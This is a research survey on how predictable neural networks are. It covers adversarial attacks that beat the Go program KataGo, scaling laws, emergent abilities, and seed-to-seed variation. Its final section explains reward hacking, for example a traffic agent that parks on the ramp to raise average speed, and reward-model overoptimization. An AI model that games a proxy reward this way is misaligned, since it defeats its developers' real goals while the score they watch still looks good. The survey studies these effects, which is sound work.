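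For the second repair, the team spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the compute that had gone into this KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The new adversary won only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the training had given some protection. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had used more compute, won 42 percent even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions.

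The third repair replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design was the cause. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of its games against a ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the problem, since a program that only plays against itself may never encounter certain positions. They found that defending against a known attack takes little compute, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much compute as the defense. They suggest ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, or training methods that find and remove such weaknesses automatically.

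## The training loss of a neural network

KataGo's rating predicted its results in ordinary games but did not predict the rare positions in which it blundered. The training loss of a neural network is also an average over many cases, and forecasting it is the clearest success of coarse prediction in machine learning. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave probability q to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −ln q, which is about 0.7 when q is 1/2 and 4.6 when q is 1/100. The training loss is the average of these losses over many tokens, and it is nearly the same as the loss on new text if training uses each text only once.

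In many families of networks, the expected loss follows a scaling law:

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν).

Here t is the number of training tokens and p the number of weights, in units that absorb the constant factors. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and weights, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents μ and ν are positive numbers fitted to measurements. If both are one third, eight times as much data halves the second term, and eight times as many weights halves the third. Hestness and colleagues reported power laws for loss in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues did so for language models in 2020. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used such laws to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between data and weights, and arrived at about 20 training tokens per weight.

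### Loss curves with the same shape

Scaling laws usually describe the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the whole course of training is predictable too. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in small images or in records of chess games. The networks had about 10 million to 80 million weights. For each size p, the team estimated t*(p), the number of training tokens that makes the best use of compute, and rescaled the loss curve:

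ℓ(x, p) = [L(x·t*(p), p) − L₀] / [L(t*(p), p) − L₀],

where x is the fraction of training completed. The numerator is the reducible loss, the part above L₀, at that moment, and the denominator is its value at the end. Every curve therefore ends at 1 by construction, but nothing in the definition forces the curves to agree earlier. They did agree: the curves for all the sizes fell onto a single one, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

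A short calculation explains why. Training takes about 6tp arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of compute fixes the product of t and p. Raising t by 1 percent and lowering p by 1 percent shrinks the data term by μ percent of itself and increases the size term by ν percent of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν).

At the end of such training, the data term is therefore r = ν/μ times the size term, whatever the size of the network. Putting this into the formula for ℓ makes p drop out:

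ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

If both exponents are one third, r is 1, and the reducible loss after an eighth of the training is 1.5 times its final value for networks of any size.

This calculation assumes the scaling law, which fits only when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, stays constant. Engineers usually lower the rate toward the end of training. This changes the shapes of the loss curves, but they still collapse. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of the noise in training, in which changing the learning-rate schedule multiplies the reducible loss by about the same factor at every network size.

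When the learning rate fell to zero, the collapse became even tighter. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different model sizes differed less than the unscaled reducible losses of a single size differed between seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It can happen because they divide each curve by its own run's final loss. A run that is 1 percent worse than average late in training usually also ends about 1 percent worse, so the division removes most of this difference. It leaves the noise added between that moment and the end, which is small when the learning rate is low. Supercollapse therefore makes the shape of a loss curve more predictable than its height. It does not let anyone forecast a run's final loss before training starts more accurately than the variation between seeds allows.

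The collapse fails when settings are scaled badly. In one test, the team gave networks of every width the same learning rate instead of adjusting it by an established rule. The rescaled curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical under both methods. In the chess experiments, the best t* grew roughly as p^1.02. When the team used p^1.2 instead, the larger networks made faster relative progress at first and slower progress later, so their curves no longer matched those of the smaller ones.

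Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, obtained the same effect in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. Models of different sizes had to share the same number of tokens per weight, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same share of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. The Llama-2 models differ from one another in tokens per weight and in the averaging share, and their curves do not collapse. Bergsma and colleagues also used the collapse to diagnose a fault in the training of a model with 1.8 billion weights. The loss visibly rose only after 90 percent of training, but comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem had begun at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on different hardware resources. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss.

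Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, found that loss curves also collapsed for text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion weights. These models needed about 200 image tokens per weight, ten times the figure for language models. After the first 15 percent of training, the curves differed no more between sizes than between seeds. The team made this comparison only for the three smallest models, which had up to 250 million weights, because they did not repeat the larger runs with other seeds.

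Researchers still disagree about why loss follows power laws. Most explanations start from the data. If the frequencies of features in text follow a power law, and networks learn the most common features first, the loss falls as a power law too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that general properties of the networks set the exponents. They derive an exponent of one third for training time from softmax, the formula that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On their account, the reducible loss falls at best in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes at least 64 times as much compute. They argue that data and architecture change only the constant factors, much as nickel and iron have the same critical exponents but different critical temperatures.

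Simon and colleagues disagree that the measured exponents look like simple fractions, and report that no theory can yet predict them reliably across realistic settings. The measurements are consistent with both views. For the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, the original analysis gave a data exponent of 0.28 and a later one gave 0.37. Both are close to one third, but a thousandfold increase in data would shrink the data term to 14 percent of its original value under the first exponent and to 8 percent under the second. A formula that fits well over the tested range can therefore forecast poorly far beyond it.

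### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists have also tried to derive the behavior of networks from the rule that updates the weights. They often study what happens as the width, the number of neurons in a layer, goes to infinity. In a network with one layer of N neurons, the output for an input x can have the form

f(x) = (1/N) · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)],

where wᵢ stands for the weights leading into neuron i, φ is the neuron's response, and aᵢ is the weight on its contribution. Training changes each neuron's weights according to the errors of f. The neurons therefore influence one another only through their common average, like the spins of the Curie-Weiss model. In a very wide layer, no single neuron noticeably affects that average. One can then ignore individual neurons and follow a single distribution of weights as it changes during training, with each neuron acting as an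 independent draw from it.

The factor 1/N forces the weights to change enough that the features can adapt to the data. With 1/√N instead, the weights of a very wide network barely move, and the network learns no new features even though its output improves. Researchers call this the lazy limit.

How closely a finite network matches the limit depends on the training. Huang and Deng describe a bound for an idealized method that adds random noise to every update. Per neuron, the gap between the network and a set of independent draws is at most a term that fades during training plus a term proportional to 1/N. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove that the infinitely wide network can learn a family of tasks from a moderate number of examples exactly when networks of moderate width can, where "moderate" means growing no faster than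 a fixed power of the input's length. This addresses the worry that infinitely many neurons might give the theoretical network abilities that no real one has. For each solution it learns this way, some finite network gives nearly the same output on every possible input. However, their learner draws networks at random in proportion to how well they fit, and they do not claim that ordinary training finds the same networks.

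*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared the theory with real networks. On an easy image task, networks only 128 units wide behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through five million images. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on a harder image task and about 4,000 on a language task. The networks agreed both in their loss and in their outputs on individual test inputs.

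On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell further behind wider ones as training went on. Part of the gap was random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N and can be removed by averaging the outputs of several networks. But an averaged group of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also differ systematically from the infinitely wide one. As in the chain of springs, it matters which quantity grows first, here size or training time. Qiu and colleagues avoid the growing gap by increasing both together.

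Trained networks can also contain parts that are not interchangeable. If the units of a layer were independent draws, removing one of several thousand would hardly matter. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel, a single position in the list of activations, made LLaDA-8B repeat the same tokens endlessly, whatever the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the strongest channel only slightly lowered the score on school mathematics problems. Even where a few weights are critical, learning may still need many others. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the critical weights of a language model and up to 36,000 of their neighbors, training always failed.

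### Why an action is harder to predict than the loss

A trained network's total loss on a set of texts is the sum of one contribution per token, much like a sum function. Suppose the loss on a single token typically varies by 3 around its mean. If the losses on a million tokens were independent, their average would vary by only 0.003. In practice, token losses are correlated within a document, but mostly not across documents. With documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.01 within each, the average would still vary by only 0.01.

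Researchers can measure a network's loss precisely because they average it over many tokens. Averaging doesn't explain why networks trained with different random seeds end with nearly the same loss, since every token in a test depends on the same weights, and a defect in them could affect all the tokens at once. Part of the reason is probably that training directly reduces the loss, so it counteracts any increase caused by the random initial weights or the order of the data, as far as the network's size and training time allow.

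An agent's decision to delete a folder lacks these advantages. It may depend on a few internal features, such as one representing that the folder holds the only backup, and a mistake isn't averaged out over other decisions. Suppose two networks differ only in their random seed, and each divides all its probability between two tokens, one of which starts the deletion. The first network gives that token a probability of 51 percent, and the second gives it 49 percent. Their losses on that token would differ by only 0.04, but if the program always picks the more likely token, only the first agent deletes the folder.

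The loss also may not reveal whether a network has learned something rare. If a feature matters for one token in ten million, and a network without it has a loss 10 higher on that token, the average loss rises by a millionth, too little to notice in a loss curve. In a toy model from *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), networks that keep their features separate learn them one after another, and the overall loss falls long before they learn the rare ones.

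Single outputs may be predictable too, since Vyas and colleagues found that they also became more alike as width grew. The averaging is over neurons, so it can help even with one input. But the agreement was weakest for hard tasks and long training, and developers train the models behind agents on hard tasks for a long time. Small differences in probability can also still reverse a close decision.

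### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues believe that regularities like these will develop into "learning mechanics", their name for a mathematical theory that starts from the rules of training and has testable predictions and explicit limits on where it applies. The theory is meant to describe the average case, whereas older learning theory often focused on worst-case guarantees that were too loose to describe real networks.

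One part of the program already works in practice. Engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one, because they can use theory to adjust the other settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same.

Their argument about safety is more indirect. They expect that governments will need to regulate AI and point out that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the quantities that matter for oversight and control. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside trained networks, by testing the field's assumptions, such as that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs. They concede that their theory would be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's features mean.

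Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the most informative networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues say that both are necessary. Another objection is that large language models are far too complex for theories of simple networks. They respond that partial theories already help, such as the one for learning rates. Other critics expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that people will stay involved for some time, which is a guess about AI progress, but they add that human oversight requires a theory people can understand, whoever discovers it.

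The most serious objection for safety is that a theory of weights and averages may never explain a model's high-level behavior, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. That is a reasonable division of labor, but it leaves the connection between the levels to future work. Networks with equal loss can also behave differently. Even in image generation, Chickering and colleagues found that the best balance of data and model size depends on how picture quality is measured, so the model with the lowest loss for its compute need not make the best pictures.

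A perfect forecast of the loss would still put only a weak limit on rare errors. The excess loss in a given context is how much higher the network's loss is, on average over the possible next tokens, than that of the best possible predictor. The excess is never negative, and its average over all contexts is the reducible loss, so if the reducible loss is 0.1, the excess can reach 10 in at most one context in a hundred. Lowering this limit to one in a billion would require a reducible loss ten million times smaller, which by Liu and Gore's sixth-root law would take 10⁴² times as much compute. Such errors may be far rarer than the limit allows, but measuring the average loss cannot establish this, and the limit applies only to contexts like those in the test data.

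## Skills that appear abruptly in training or with scale

A language model can gain a skill abruptly while its average loss hardly changes. An early example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If a text introduces "Zora Bexley" and later mentions "Zora", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Bexley" next. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that transformers form these heads within a short stretch of training, and that the models' predictions start to benefit much more from earlier text at the same time. The overall loss shows only a small bump. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, put this stage at about 2.5 billion tokens, less than 1 percent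 of the training of the models they studied.

Power and colleagues (2022) described a much slower case, now called grokking. They trained small networks on problems such as addition modulo a prime p, in which numbers start again from 0 after p − 1, like hours on a clock. The networks soon memorized the training examples but failed on other sums. In some runs they learned to solve those too, but only after about a thousand times as many training steps. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that one such network adds by treating numbers as rotations and combining them with trigonometry. This mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor, and accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorized answers. Their measure of this growth would have given advance warning of the jump, but they could construct it only after they understood the finished network.

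Wei and colleagues (2022) collected examples of jumps in performance that occur with scale instead of training time. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small language models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

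### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that harsh scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task requires a 30-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, scores 0.90³⁰, or about 4 percent. At 0.95 the score is 21 percent, and at 0.99 it is 74 percent. The skill seems to appear abruptly, although accuracy per token rose by only nine percentage points. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

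Such a jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, but one can predict it by forecasting the accuracy per token and raising it to the 30th power. The calculation magnifies errors in the forecast, since a forecast of 0.98 instead of 0.97 changes the predicted score from 40 to 55 percent. It also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a model with an accuracy of 0.90 per token makes all its mistakes in a tenth of its answers, it scores 90 percent instead of 4 percent.

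Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8 percent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, remained abrupt.

Jumps during training can also appear in the probability a model gives to the correct token. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. In one test, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability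 of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

A probability can jump even if the scores behind it change smoothly. With two candidate tokens, for example, the probability of one rises from 5 to 95 percent as its score goes from 3 below the other's to 3 above. An intervention by Baherwani and colleagues gives better evidence of a change inside the network. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, which recovered most of the gain. They also trained a small transformer to compute each of 16 output bits from three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, and each step came when the network learned which input bits mattered for one of the outputs. When they steered the attention toward the right bits from the start, the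 steps disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once, so these jumps reflect a change inside the network and not just the way its output was scored.

### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained networks from 200 seeds at each size, whereas most studies of emergent abilities train only one network per size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped.

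Suppose successful training runs score 90 percent and failed ones score 0. If the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises from 36 to 54 percent, while the most common score goes from 0 to 90 percent. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the random seeds. On counting, a similar task, the average score fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

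Zhao and colleagues found that highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But successful runs were a majority only in larger networks, so the size at which one series of models suddenly gains a skill is a poor estimate of the size the skill requires. The split between successful and failed runs remained when the team measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so harsh scoring didn't cause it.

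They then tried this with language models. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each with a different random seed. They trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, some copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored around 25 percent or higher. Resetting part of a finished model takes less compute than training many models from scratch, but it is weaker evidence about how often full training runs would differ in this way.

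Training runs can also score nearly the same on an ordinary test and still differ greatly on other questions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary test questions, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The runs were also tested on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

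Many of the runs had apparently learned the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs relying on this shortcut and the runs using grammar lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

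Newer studies with many seeds have similar results. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty complete training runs of Pythia models. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. But two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally common answers, this means the two runs give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

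Seeds also affect properties that matter for safety. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some measures of cognitive bias were near zero for one seed and much higher for another, though averages over three seeds showed a stable pattern.

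### Which quantities are self-averaging

A forecast of average performance is accurate for a single network only if networks perform similarly. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. Most of this variation came from the limited number of test images, since each network's mistakes were almost independent from image to image. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimate was about the same for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, but rose to 0.26 points when the networks classified sketches.

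Accuracy on familiar inputs therefore behaves much like a self-averaging quantity, though Jordan did not test whether the spread vanishes as networks grow. But if a share s of runs has a particular skill and the rest lack it completely, the standard deviation between runs in that skill is √(s(1 − s)). This is 0 when no run has the skill, 50 percentage points when half of them do, and 10 points when 99 percent do. As networks grow and more runs acquire the skill, the spread first increases and then decreases. For one particular network, the hardest skills to predict are probably those that only some networks of its size acquire.

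An average over many skills can hide differences in which skills each training run produces. Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills, and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one, independently of the others. Any two runs then differ on about 500 skills, but their total scores typically vary by only 1.6 percentage points. The differences don't cancel out this way if the skills share a requirement. For example, the Qwen models that had not learned the answer format failed nearly every exam question.

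### Competition between solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests why learning might switch abruptly from one solution to another. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. A solution in this theory is a whole region of weights around a minimum of the loss. After n examples, the probability of a region is proportional to a quantity Z, with

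−log Z ≈ nℓ + λ log n.

Here ℓ is the loss at the minimum, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. A simple solution has a low λ because it lies in a broad basin, where many settings of the weights do almost equally well.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula to compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a lower loss. If the complex solution's λ is higher by a and its loss is lower by b, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple solution is

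a log n − bn.

Since n grows faster than log n, the complex solution eventually becomes more probable, and the change can be sudden. If a is 10 and b is 0.01, the odds at 8,000 examples are about 19,000 to 1 in favor of the simple solution. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and at 10,000 the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favor of the complex one. The theory's term for this switch from one dominant region to another is a phase transition, with the number of examples as the control parameter. The two regions exchange dominance much as the two states of a magnet do in a first-order transition.

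Ordinary training follows a single network and doesn't compute such probabilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that later training steps act like larger values of n. In support, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized. The theory fits the 100 BERT runs less well. For two solutions with the same loss, it predicts an increasingly strong preference for the simpler one as data accumulate, yet the runs ended in both basins. Training probably left many of them in whichever basin they reached early.

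The BERT runs support the main claim of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, that equal performance can hide different internal solutions. They worry that an AI system might learn a simple rule that complies with its developers' wishes on most training examples, instead of the complicated values the developers intended. They therefore want a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behavior in new situations. They compare AI developers, who have managed so far by trial and error, to early steam engineers, who did the same until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory necessary. However, McCoy and colleagues found the difference between their runs without looking inside them, although they had to suspect the shortcut first to write questions on which it fails.

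### Testing for a phase transition

A strict phase transition exists only in an infinite system, so one steep curve isn't enough to establish that an abrupt shift is a phase transition. To test for one, researchers have to choose a control parameter and an order parameter, and then check whether the shift keeps getting sharper as they enlarge the system.

The 30-token answer fails this test. Its score rises from 4 to 74 percent as the error rate per token falls from 10 to 1 percent. The score for a 300-token answer rises by a similar amount as the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent. Both rises require a tenfold drop in the error rate, so a longer answer moves the jump to a lower error rate without making it sharper. The test is also harder to apply to the emergent abilities of larger models, because model size is already the control parameter and something else has to serve as the size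 of the system.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test for addition modulo p in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They varied the share of all p² sums that a network was trained on, and enlarged the system by increasing p. Their order parameter compares how much the network's activations vary along their five main directions with how much they vary along the others. It is high when the network represents numbers in a few organized patterns. They used 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination, and later added primes up to 397.

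As p grew, the order parameter rose over a narrower range of training shares. Bi and colleagues calculated a ratio that describes the shape of the distribution across seeds. At a true threshold, this ratio should be the same for every prime p, and the curves for different primes did cross close together, at a training share of about 0.4. The peak in the variation between seeds also kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off, the pattern expected from a gradual change.

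This is fairly good evidence for a transition, though the primes span less than a factor of ten and Bi and colleagues compared only two curves. They enlarged the task but not the network, which might become too small for the task at much larger p. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order.

Other papers on grokking vary a different setting or measure something else. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) varies weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) and *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) study bursts in the gradients, which are used to update the weights. The largest bursts grow with the size of the system, as they would near a critical point, but this doesn't show that generalization begins more sharply in larger networks.

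Outside grokking, *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) examines how accuracy drops abruptly when inputs become noisy. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a tiny character-level model on Shakespeare and found a point early in training when it began to produce real words, with no visible change in the loss. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* fits S-shaped curves to 12 abilities of language models and reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one. Good fits are useful for forecasting, but they don't establish that a change is abrupt, because a gradual change can also produce an S-shaped curve.

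Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare the training that follows pretraining to crystallization. They asked two models with 7 to 8 billion weights for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, and began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from formal phrases to jokes. Before this training, the distribution of answers depended heavily on how the reply began. After training on example responses, a model gave nearly the same distribution however its reply began, and that distribution resembled one of the original 100. Later training mostly concentrated the answers on choices that this distribution already favored, but the answers didn't concentrate this way when the models chose a number from 1 to 500.

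The models' answers thus became easier to predict from one wording to another, which is useful whether or not the analogy holds. The evidence for the analogy is weaker. Samanta and colleagues picked the original distribution that best matched the later ones, so some resemblance was likely. They also compared only four stages of training, too few to show how abruptly the change happened.

| Study | Control parameter | Order parameter | Did the researchers enlarge the system? |
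|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Share of sums used in training | Concentration of activations in a few directions | Yes, the task; the shift sharpened |
| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* | Weight decay | Whether and when the network generalizes | In part: three network sizes, too few settings for a full test |
| *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* | Training time | Effective dimension of gradient bursts | Yes, the network; the bursts grew |
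| *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* | Amount of noise | Accuracy | Yes, the network; the shift narrowed |
| Hong and Hong | Training step | Share of real words and related statistics | No, one model |
| Samanta and colleagues | Stage of training | Similarity to one original distribution | No, two models of similar size |

A sharp jump in an order parameter can also have a simpler cause. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models to complete sentences with a particular word instead of a near-synonym, such as "shame" instead of "guilt". Often the loss fell steadily, but the correct word never became more likely than the near-synonym. Their order parameter combines the model's probabilities with the similarity of the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It sometimes jumped within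 a single training step.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested whether the embeddings were reorganizing, as a phase transition in their geometry would require. They used a training method that leaves the embeddings unchanged, and the jumps still occurred for several sentences. They concluded that the jumps come from the softmax formula. Their theory still predicted, to within 2.1 percent, the critical learning rate of a model they had not used to fit it. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict where a shift will happen even when it isn't a phase transition.

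## Agents that optimize a flawed reward

In reinforcement learning, a program lets an agent act, scores each result with a reward, and adjusts the agent's weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. As the agent becomes more capable, a different strategy may start to earn a higher reward. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which is easier to measure and usually rises and falls with the true reward, what they actually want. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on the proxy without doing what the developers want.

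### The car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the blood sugar of a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, and others left something out, such as the political downsides of COVID restrictions. They varied each agent's capability by changing its network size, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations, and its training time. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

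In the traffic example, the agent drives a car merging onto a busy highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slows the many cars already on the highway.

Suppose 39 cars are on a 2-kilometer stretch of highway, and the agent drives the fortieth. If it merges, all 40 travel at 20 meters per second and take 100 seconds each. If it stays on the ramp, the other 39 speed up to 22 meters per second, and the average speed rises to about 21.5, even though the parked car's speed counts as zero. But if the car waits for twenty minutes, the average travel time rises to about 121 seconds, and it keeps rising as long as the car stays on the ramp.

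Pan and colleagues found several such thresholds, at which the agent's behavior changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. They called these phase transitions, but they did not test whether the change becomes sharper as a system grows, so "abrupt shift" is the safer term.

They also tried to detect the change by comparing an unknown agent's action probabilities with those of a trusted agent. Different detectors did best in different environments, and none worked well in all of them. Such a detector can at best detect a switch that has already happened, and it may also flag an agent that acts differently because it is better.

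### Smooth over-optimization

Other agents get worse so smoothly that a short formula describes the decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the human and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

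They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain in true reward was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

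where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, more optimization lowers the true reward.

For best-of-n sampling, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 0.9 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at about 1.01 with 430 answers to choose from. With 60,000 answers it would still be 0.85, so sampling 140 times as many answers would reduce the gain by only a sixth. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made the height of the peak predictable.

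Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, the true reward rises on average half as much as the proxy. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors grow as answers become less like the ones it learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers become very long.

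Unlike in the traffic example, the larger agent did not exploit the proxy more. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at nearly the same d, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later work extends the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the one for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. In their simplified model, the gain is at most

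σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of many random draws from a bell curve lies only a few standard deviations above the mean. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The bound says how much improvement the data can support, but it does not describe the decline that follows.

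### When the decline is smooth and when it jumps

Suppose an honest strategy earns 10 on both the true reward and the proxy. An exploit earns 0 on the true reward and 5 + c on the proxy, where c is the agent's skill at the exploit. An agent that always picks the strategy with the higher proxy reward chooses the honest strategy at c = 4.9 and the exploit at c = 5.1. Its true reward drops from 10 to 0, but developers who watch only the proxy see just a small rise, from 10 to 10.1.

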